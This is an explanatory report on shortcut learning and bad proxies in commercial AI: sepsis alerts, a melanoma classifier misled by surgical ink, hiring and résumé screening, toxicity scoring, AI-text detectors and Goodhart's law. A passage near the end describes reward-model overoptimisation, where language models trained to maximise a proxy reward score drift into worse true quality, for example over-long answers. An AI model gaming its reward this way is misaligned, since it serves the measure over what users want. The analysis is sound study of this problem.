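Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals had version 2 as of August 2025 and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

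Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, did worse at every site. If version 2 depended on doctors' orders as heavily as version 1 seems to have, its AUROC should have fallen much further.

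These results may somewhat overstate how well the model performs. Staff were receiving the alerts, and an alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. A false alarm could therefore contribute to a patient being counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the hospitals introduced version 2. On Epic's advice, they also excluded patients who met the definition within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

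Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals so that live alerts would not influence the results. Because no one there acted on the scores, this is evidence about a marketed product and not a system in use. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had trained the model to predict. Excluding scores generated after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference for Sepsis-3 or for a definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses, and only a small difference for Medicare's.

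But when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance did not significantly degrade before doctors recognised sepsis. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had simply lost a useful cue, both measures should have got worse. More likely, excluding these scores left a different mix of patients, in which sepsis was more common. Version 2 may still use lactate orders at these hospitals, but the fall to 0.75 doesn't establish that it does.

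Discarding late predictions cannot fix a problem with how sepsis is defined. Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, counts an infection only if doctors took cultures and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis was never treated counts as not having had it. Patients also tend to meet the definition late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about it than on a busy ward. Still, a warning two hours before the patient meets the definition, about the median at one of Wong and colleagues' four sites, may be later than many doctors would want.

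### One model, two scores

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 had an AUROC of either 0.86 or 0.62 at three hospitals near Boston, depending on how the researchers calculated it. They ran the standard version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations, without retraining it on local records. To get 0.86, they gave each patient one score, using the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else.

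This is the more common method, but it relies on hindsight, because a doctor looking at an alert doesn't know whether sepsis will begin in the next eight hours. The method also ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. So Tuttle and colleagues also checked, for every hour of the stay, how well recent scores separated patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours from those who would not. The average AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

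This drop does not show a shortcut, because the researchers had asked a harder question without removing any information about doctors' orders. The 0.62 is also not typical of version 2. Dutta and colleagues also assessed individual predictions over eight hours and found 0.84, perhaps because their hospitals had retrained the model.

The averaging may also explain some of the difference. At the Boston hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and high scores were most common just after arrival. Pooling predictions from every hour raises a model's measured performance if it scores new arrivals highly, much as pooling X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study raised the measured performance of a network that could tell two hospitals apart. Comparing patients at the same hour of their stay removes this effect.

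Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours to spare their staff, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting then hides the later alert that would have been useful. The drop came from a setting the hospital chooses, with no change to the model, so inspecting the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

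### Surgical ink and a melanoma classifier

In the sepsis studies, researchers inferred a shortcut from hospital records. Researchers testing a skin-lesion classifier could themselves add the cue, the surgical ink that D'Amour and colleagues discussed. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of FotoFinder's Moleanalyzer Pro, which was approved as a medical device in Europe.

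The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 of them benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink on the surrounding skin. Without ink, the software correctly classified 84.1% of the moles as benign (its specificity), with 17 false alarms. With ink, specificity fell to 45.8%, with 58 false alarms. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked photographs, specificity rose to 97.2%, with three false alarms.

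Because the same moles appeared in each set, the ink almost certainly caused the extra false alarms. Why the software responded to ink is less certain. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training pictures may have had ink beside them more often than benign moles did. The software also did better on cropped photographs than on uncropped ones taken without ink, so other things around the mole may have misled it as well.

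The experiment shows a shortcut in a marketed product, but it doesn't show how often clinics submit marked photographs or what they do with the results. The software recognised 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so the likely harm is unnecessary worry and surgery rather than a missed melanoma.

Later tests measured the product's overall accuracy. A systematic review, *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, lists a 2020 German study in which the software recognised 35 of 36 melanomas and wrongly flagged 8 of 36 other lesions. In a 2021 Canadian study, it recognised 52 of 59 melanomas and wrongly flagged 32 of 150 other lesions. Neither result shows whether the software still reacts to ink.

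FotoFinder's software did worse than expected in an Australian primary-care clinic. Specialists consulted for *Implementation of artificial intelligence for the detection of cutaneous melanoma* speculated that the company had trained it in Germany on skin without sun damage, which would make the cause a distribution shift. FotoFinder has since been collecting pictures of sun-damaged skin to improve the software, but these would not stop it from reacting to ink.

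### Tumour images

Evidence from pathology is at an earlier stage. Researchers have trained models to predict a tumour's mutations from microscope images, hoping to get results faster and more cheaply than with molecular tests. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study that compared leading methods on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

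In one of the study's examples, a mutation in the gene BRAF often occurs with microsatellite instability, a build-up of small errors in repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore appear to detect the mutation when it has only learned to detect the instability. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within a single group, such as tumours that all had the instability or breast cancers that were all high-grade.

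The fall is probably not all due to shortcuts, because tumours within a group resemble each other more, which could make the task harder for any method. A comparison with existing practice is easier to interpret, since for some tasks the models were right just over 80% of the time, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists assess anyway, gave about 75%. As with Epic's first sepsis model, much of the apparent skill came from information clinicians already had. But these were research models, so the study shows what could go wrong in a future product, not what has gone wrong in clinics.

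### Lower accuracy without a known shortcut

Aidoc, a medical software company, sells a program that checks chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) compared its output with radiologists' reports on 30,678 scans from a health system with 17 facilities. The program flagged 86.8% of the scans with a clot, down from 94.9% in the test Aidoc submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It correctly passed 99.1% of the scans without a clot, up from 94.0% or 90.1% in that test (the paper gives both figures).

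A stricter threshold for flagging scans would also produce more missed clots and fewer false alarms, so the missed clots alone don't show that the program had lost a cue it depended on. Mansuri and colleagues suggest that differences in patients, scanning methods and software version may explain the results, but they could not confirm that the hospitals were running the FDA-cleared version.

The program found 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main branching of the lung arteries but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches the study distinguished, which radiologists also find difficult. It did better when the scan showed strain on the right side of the heart, finding 95.2% of clots in those scans and 82.2% in the others, and the link remained after adjustment for the clot's location and age. Heart strain could be a shortcut, as chest tubes could be for collapsed lungs, or it could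 accompany larger clots that are easier to see. The program was less sensitive in use than in its FDA test, but a shortcut has not been demonstrated, because no one edited the signs of strain out of the scans to see whether the program then missed more clots.

Tests before sale could reveal shortcuts, but few products undergo demanding ones. A 2025 review by Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, cited by Mansuri and colleagues, found that only 5% of the radiology AI devices cleared by the FDA had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data. Fewer than 2% had support from randomised trials. Almost all (97%) reached the market through a route that requires manufacturers to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Nearly half of the FDA's summaries left out the study design or the number of cases, so hospitals could not tell from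 them whether the test could have revealed a shortcut. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems also commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without checking them on their own patients.

### Why no study traces a shortcut to an injured patient

None of these studies reaches the fourth level. Most measured predictions rather than what happened to patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure effects on deaths, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess patients' outcomes. Dutta and colleagues mention one study that reported a result for patients. After a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would lower the death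 rate even if the alert had saved nobody.

The records that researchers use also leave out the most important patients, those whose condition clinicians missed. In the study of Aidoc's program, a clot counted only if a radiologist had reported it. If the radiologist and the program both overlooked a clot, the scan counted as a correct negative. The sepsis studies likewise leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

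Even when a patient is known to have died, it is hard to tell whether a shortcut caused the death. Roughly one in ten of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital, and some people with sepsis die despite prompt treatment. To apply the but-for test, an investigator would need to know when the software would have issued an alert without the shortcut, whether staff would have acted on it, and whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. Hospitals can't easily determine even the first of these, because Epic's model is proprietary.

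A model with a shortcut like the one suspected in Epic's first version gives no warning when no doctor suspects sepsis, but the patient would have had no warning without the software either. She is worse off only if the software changed what people did, for instance because a nurse took the low score as reassurance or managers had dropped the regular checks. Tracing a patient's death to the shortcut therefore also requires evidence about how the hospital relied on the alert. A chart lists the tests a doctor ordered, but it is unlikely to record a call that a nurse decided not to make because the score was low.

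## Do AI systems for hiring, moderation and language rely on shortcuts in use?

Someone testing hiring software can submit the same application twice and change one thing, such as the applicant's name or the wall behind her. Researchers studying a sepsis alert have to work with the patients who came in, so it is much easier to show that an incidental cue affects the output of hiring software. It is harder to learn what happened to real people, because the test applicants are invented and no employer turned them down. The four levels of evidence from the medical cases still apply, with recruiters, moderators and teachers in place of hospital staff.

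### A bookshelf in a video interview

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sold software that scored job applicants on five personality traits, including conscientiousness and neuroticism, from videos of their interview answers. The software's developers said it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. Retorio told employers that the profile showed how well a person fitted a team "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity".

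Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested the software in 2021 with several hundred clips. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes two set-ups, both designed to change one factor per comparison. In one, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while changing her outfit. In the other, video producers altered existing recordings of a varied group of people but kept each person's face, words and gestures exactly the same.

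An AI product for screening job videos rated one man much more conscientious and significantly less neurotic when a bookshelf or a picture was added to his background, according to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*. It rated an actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. When journalists darkened a Black woman's video, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the product supposedly analyzed voices.

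The edited videos are the better evidence, because nothing about the man changed when the producers put a bookshelf behind him, whereas an actress may hold herself slightly differently in a headscarf. The software clearly responded to the background. Whether that was a shortcut depends on what Retorio had trained it to predict. The bookshelf was an incidental cue if the target was the applicant's actual personality, but it may have been a fair predictor of the impression applicants make on people watching the video, since people also judge each other by their bookshelves. Retorio made a similar argument, saying that such things count in an ordinary job interview too. On that reading, though, the software reproduced the snap judgements that employers presumably bought it to avoid.

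The tests examined a marketed product but did not involve real applicants, so they don't show that anyone lost a job because of a plain wall. Retorio's website now advertises AI coaching for sales and onboarding.

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) found similar instability in Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from text. They used the résumés and online profiles of 94 graduate students in technical subjects. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. Its scores for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile correlated at only 0.23 to 0.53, depending on the trait. A common rule of thumb in psychological testing is that this correlation should be at least 0.90 before anyone uses a test to make decisions about individuals.

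Humantic AI's scores for résumés with a link to the applicant's LinkedIn page had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.69 with its scores for the same résumés without the link. The researchers ran the two versions about four months apart, so a software update could explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because scores for identical résumés submitted a month apart had correlations above 0.96.

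A file format is not a sign of character, so these results are a good reason not to trust the scores. They are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the format may have changed which words the program extracted. Rhea and colleagues also mention an automated phone interview that Hilke Schellmann, one of the team, had tested earlier. It gave her a score for competence in English although she had spoken only German or Chinese.

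### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to screen applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 such models pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. The models had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

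GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose applicants with White names more often than those with Black names, by 2.12 percentage points. In 94% of the 24,024 pairs, the name made no difference. In the rest, the model chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

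Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's racial gap exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The 1.6-point figure is adjusted to compare applications for the same kind of job at the same employer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same experiment, which is about the size of the model's gap.

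This looks more like a reproduced preference than a shortcut. GPT-3.5 learned from text that people wrote, and its gap was in the same direction as the gap among human recruiters and roughly the same size. Gao and colleagues think the later reversal came from the extra training developers now use to shape a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after such training. It is also hard to call any of these gaps a shortcut, because the study had no record of which applicants would have done the job well. It can show that the name changed the decision, which is objectionable enough, but not that it made the decision less accurate.

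Keita and colleagues asked five models for salary estimates instead. They turned each of 2,484 résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same jobs, education and skills. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek favoured women in Gao and colleagues' interviews and men in these salary estimates, though the two teams may have used different versions of the models.

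The male and female versions of the résumés also differed in wording. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man as "technical" and a "technical lead". To separate the effect of wording from that of gender, the researchers gave 300 résumés identical descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still estimated higher pay for men when acting as ordinary recruiters, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. An employer might regard "technical lead" as relevant to pay, so part of the overall gap reflects how people describe men and women rather than a reaction to gender itself.

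Employers pay men and women differently, so a model that estimates a slightly lower salary for a woman could be predicting the labour market accurately. The estimate would do harm only if an employer took it as advice about what to offer her. That harm would come from the choice of existing pay as the prediction target, and removing incidental cues from the training data would not prevent it.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model had to choose between two résumés, its choice depended significantly on which one came first, a cue that has nothing to do with the applicants or the labour market. An employer could reduce this problem by asking twice with the order reversed, or by having the model score each résumé separately. Roy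 and colleagues also found that numerical scores reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail verdicts.

In all three audits the researchers wrote their own prompts, so the results concern models that anyone can buy, not the hiring software that a particular employer runs. Small changes in the set-up can greatly affect the results. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the company, and gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of Black and female applicants. The closest thing to evidence of harm is a lawsuit against Workday, whose screening software many large companies use. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants, but the ruling doesn't establish that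 the claims are true.

### Identity words and the toxicity scorer

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that rates how "toxic" a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw lists a tool built on it that helps human moderators at the *New York Times* review comments.

In Jigsaw's early tests, reported in 2018, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores because they named an identity. The likely reason is that words like "gay" appeared more often in abusive comments than in friendly ones in the training data. A model could then do well on similar comments by treating the word as a sign of abuse. This closely fits the definition of a shortcut, since a high score for such a harmless sentence is plainly wrong.

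Later studies extended the finding, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or examined the service. Perspective disproportionately flagged posts by and about LGBTQ people, insults that a group has reclaimed, and African American English. It also missed a lot of real abuse. For example, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

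The bias against African American English is harder to classify than the reaction to "gay". The model may have taken a shortcut by learning that features of the dialect tended to accompany abuse, in which case the remedy is more varied training comments. Or the people who labelled the comments may have found the dialect itself rude, in which case the model accurately learned their prejudice and the comments need new labels. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell which happened, because Jigsaw did not document who the labellers were or which texts they saw.

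Jigsaw published its finding about identity words and held a public competition to reduce the bias, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. It also retrained the model several times without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard collection of text snippets with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Lower scores overall don't show that the shortcut had gone, and studies from 2021 still found that harmless posts by LGBTQ people received high toxicity scores.

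According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, partly because there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Its flaw may persist in other systems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable groups. Developers at Google and elsewhere have also used Perspective to filter toxic text out of language models' training data, which removed any harmless text it wrongly flagged as well. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this leaves the models worse at understanding people who write in the ways Perspective wrongly flags.

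The evidence shows a shortcut in a system that people relied on, but it doesn't show how many people had a harmless comment blocked. That number also depended on the threshold each publisher chose and on whether a moderator overruled the score.

Bayerischer Rundfunk tested four commercial image moderation systems that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. Using more than 3,000 images, it found that they often rated pictures of women higher than pictures of men. Two of the systems gave a low rating to video of a bare-chested male reporter, but rated him as very suggestive when he put on a black bra, even though it covered more of his body. Bayerischer Rundfunk says that such ratings make pictures of women less visible online.

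### Predictable prose and AI detectors

Schools and publishers use detectors to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Many of the early ones relied on perplexity, a measure of how far a text surprises a language model. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to word $i$ after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10; at one in fifty, it would be 50. A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its text tends to have low perplexity. But people who know fewer English words also choose likely ones.

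Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays, but on average labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, adds that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and that all seven flagged the same 18.

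All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, which suggests that running a second detector before accusing a student would help less than a teacher might expect. If the detectors had made their errors independently at those average rates, all seven would have wrongly flagged no more than about three of the same essays. They were probably responding to the same feature of the writing, and the 18 essays did have significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

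The two groups of essays differed in topic and writers' age as well as first language, so Liang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by editing the essays. When ChatGPT made the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them, even though a machine had now edited the text. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged significantly more. Changing the wording also made machine-written text harder to detect. After ChatGPT rewrote its own college admission essays in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

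This is an unusually clear example of a shortcut in a commercial product. Predictable wording distinguished machine text from fluent human writing, but not reliably from the writing of people with limited English. The study counted how often the detectors flagged text but did not follow any student who was accused. Its figures come from detectors of early 2023 and text from an early version of ChatGPT. They do not establish error rates for detectors in 2026, which may rely on other features and have to recognise text from very different models.

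### Answering from the shape of the sentence

Language models can learn a related shortcut, relying on the grammar of a question to answer it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where is Paris located?", which a model should answer with "France". A model that has seen this grammatical pattern mostly in geography questions may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

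To see whether models learn this, the researchers further trained three sizes of an open model, OLMo-2, on 21,606 short factual statements. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, had its own sentence pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the statements correctly when the pattern matched the kind of fact, but only 40% to 51% when the same facts were put into a pattern used for another kind, and the largest model did worst. When key words were replaced with their opposites, the models still gave the answer counted as correct 90% to 93% of the time. When they were replaced with random words, that fell to 24% at most. The pattern alone was therefore usually not enough to produce the answer, and the Paris example makes the effect look stronger than it was in this experiment.

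The researchers had built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, so this experiment shows only that models can learn such a shortcut. They then tested existing models on two standard tasks, judging the mood of a tweet and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reworded the instructions with synonyms and compared patterns that seemed familiar to a model with patterns that did not.

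| Model | Tweets, familiar pattern | Tweets, other pattern | Sentence pairs, familiar pattern | Sentence pairs, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

These drops are probably overestimates. Shaib and colleagues did not know how often each pattern had appeared in each model's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that was only sensitive to wording would tend to do better on close variants of instructions it had already handled, regardless of what it had learned about grammar and subject. OLMo-2-7B is also the only one of the four models known to have been trained on these tasks, so they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 "speculative".

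The study did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence about whether the best current models still do this. It is also unclear what harm would follow. A company that sorts customer complaints with a language model might get worse results after rewriting the model's instructions, but the study did not examine any such company.

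### What outsiders can and cannot test

The experiments with bookshelves, bras and simplified essays, like the test with surgical ink, are better proof that a cue affects the output than the studies of Epic's sepsis model. But the sepsis researchers had real patients' records and could count how many patients the alert missed. Hiring has no equivalent, because only the employer knows whom it rejected, and even the employer doesn't know how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Of the cases here, the toxicity scorer has the best evidence from a system in use, but nobody has traced a person's injury to the cue in any of them.

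Limited access is a large part of the problem. Companies usually run their models on their own servers, so outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs. Bayerischer Rundfunk notes that an experiment is often the only way to study such a system. It may be possible to take apart a program that runs on one's own phone or computer, but some manufacturers build in protection against this, and some methods are illegal. Terms of service may also forbid automated queries or invented users, and most of these tests needed one or the other.

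Even a tester with full use of the product sees only part of the decision. Humantic AI and Crystal also scored how well applicants suited a job, but Rhea and colleagues left these scores out because they didn't know how an employer would define the ideal candidate or where it would set the threshold. They therefore could not test for discrimination in hiring, which they say someone would have to do employer by employer. Access to training data could help answer different questions, such as whether Perspective's labellers disliked African American English, or whether GPT-4o had learned from the tasks in Shaib and colleagues' test.

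A finding can also stop being true when the company changes its model. The company retrained Perspective without announcing it, so two studies a year apart might have examined different models under the same name. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text before the service closes. After that, researchers will be able to look up those scores but not change a word in a text and get a new one.

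## What goes wrong when a system is trained on a substitute for what matters?

A model that has learned a shortcut uses the wrong cue to predict the right target. A bad proxy is a different problem because the target itself is wrong, and the model may predict it perfectly. If Perspective's labellers disliked African American English, the fault was in the labels the model was trained to predict, and there was no shortcut to remove.

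The invented sepsis alert had both faults. It used lactate orders as a shortcut, and its developers could have weakened that reliance by adding charts from hospitals that order few lactate tests. The model would then have needed other signs that a doctor was about to order antibiotics. But it would still have been trained to predict antibiotic orders, so even with charts from another hundred hospitals, patients whose sepsis no doctor noticed would be labeled as not having sepsis. One fault can also make the other more likely, as probably happened in the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

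A bad proxy is hard to notice because accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with the proxy itself. A model that predicts the wrong thing well will therefore pass, even at a new hospital. To find the fault, someone has to separately measure what people care about.

### Goodhart's law

Discussions of proxies usually start from Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

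*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail as a substitute for a goal. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Very high scores may occur under conditions in which the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. People may change the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. Someone with other aims may also exploit the measure, as people in colonial India supposedly did when they bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

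The effect of lucky errors is unavoidable with any inexact measure, and it has a simple formula. Let $V$ be the true value of a candidate and $E$ the error in measuring it, so that the proxy is $P = V + E$. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P] = P \times \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(E)}$$

A high score can come from high value (V) or from a favourable error (E). On average, the fraction of a score that comes from value is var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). If var(V) is 80 and var(E) is 20, that fraction is 0.8, so candidates who score 10 are worth 8 on average and candidates who score 30 are worth 24. The average shortfall grows with the score, from 2 to 6 in this example.

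They are still the best candidates, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which proves a version of this formula, points out that if nothing else were wrong, the true value would always rise with the proxy. In its experiments, however, the researchers optimised language models to score well with a reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is, and used a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

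Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce that fall. The paper attributes it mainly to the move into unfamiliar conditions. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the language model might learn to write past the length where extra words help.

Reward models trained on more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. This fits the distinction between the two faults, because the gold model supplied the labels, and a reward model that disagreed with it had not learned them well enough. The paper mentions another gap, between the labels and what people really want, but its experiments leave that out. More labels of the same kind would not close this second gap.

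### When more selection does harm

Optimisation can also backfire because of how a proxy's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) compare normally distributed errors with errors that follow a power law, where huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. With normal errors, the proxy becomes less useful among the top scorers only very slowly. If the errors have a thicker tail than the true value, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and past some point choosing a higher score gives a worse result. In these thicker-tailed cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top 49% when proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, and no more narrowly than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99.

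Those results assume that the errors are unrelated to the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If $V$ and $E$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$, the fraction in the formula becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(V) + c}{\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(E) + 2c}$$

The fraction stays positive as long as the true value varies more than the errors do. It can turn negative if the errors vary more and tend to be low where the true value is high. For example, if var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and $c$ = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and the highest scorers are on average worse than a random pick. A hospital that used spending as a proxy for illness would have this problem if it spent least on its sickest patients.

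Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example in which thinner-tailed errors do more damage than thicker-tailed ones, the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. A developer therefore needs to know whose scores a proxy's errors distort as well as how large the errors are.

### Two groups and one cut-off

Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in one group and $800 on patients in another, and offers extra help to anyone whose predicted annual cost is at least $8,000. If a model predicts cost perfectly, patients in the first group qualify with eight illnesses, while those in the second need ten. A patient with nine illnesses gets help only if she belongs to the first group. More data would not change this, because the predictions are already correct.

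The difference in spending was in the records before anyone used them to choose patients. Goodhart's law does not explain the gap, because nobody has been trying to influence the measure.

Taking information away from the model can make it better at finding the sickest patients, even though it becomes worse at predicting cost. Suppose its inputs include the number of illnesses each patient has but not her group or her past spending. If the groups are the same size and equally ill, its best prediction is $900 per illness for everyone, and it admits patients from both groups at nine illnesses.

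In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that developers should leave out a feature if, once the other features are known, its association with the proxy is opposite in direction to its association with the true outcome. The proof covers models that are linear in that feature. Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending itself, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime.

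Extra information generally helps if the proxy differs from the goal only by independent noise, but it is hard to know whether that is the case. Nobody records all the crimes people commit, for example, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate them, and a developer has to make assumptions about them.

### The care-management algorithm

Researchers in health care have compared a proxy in real use with what it was meant to represent. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

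The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

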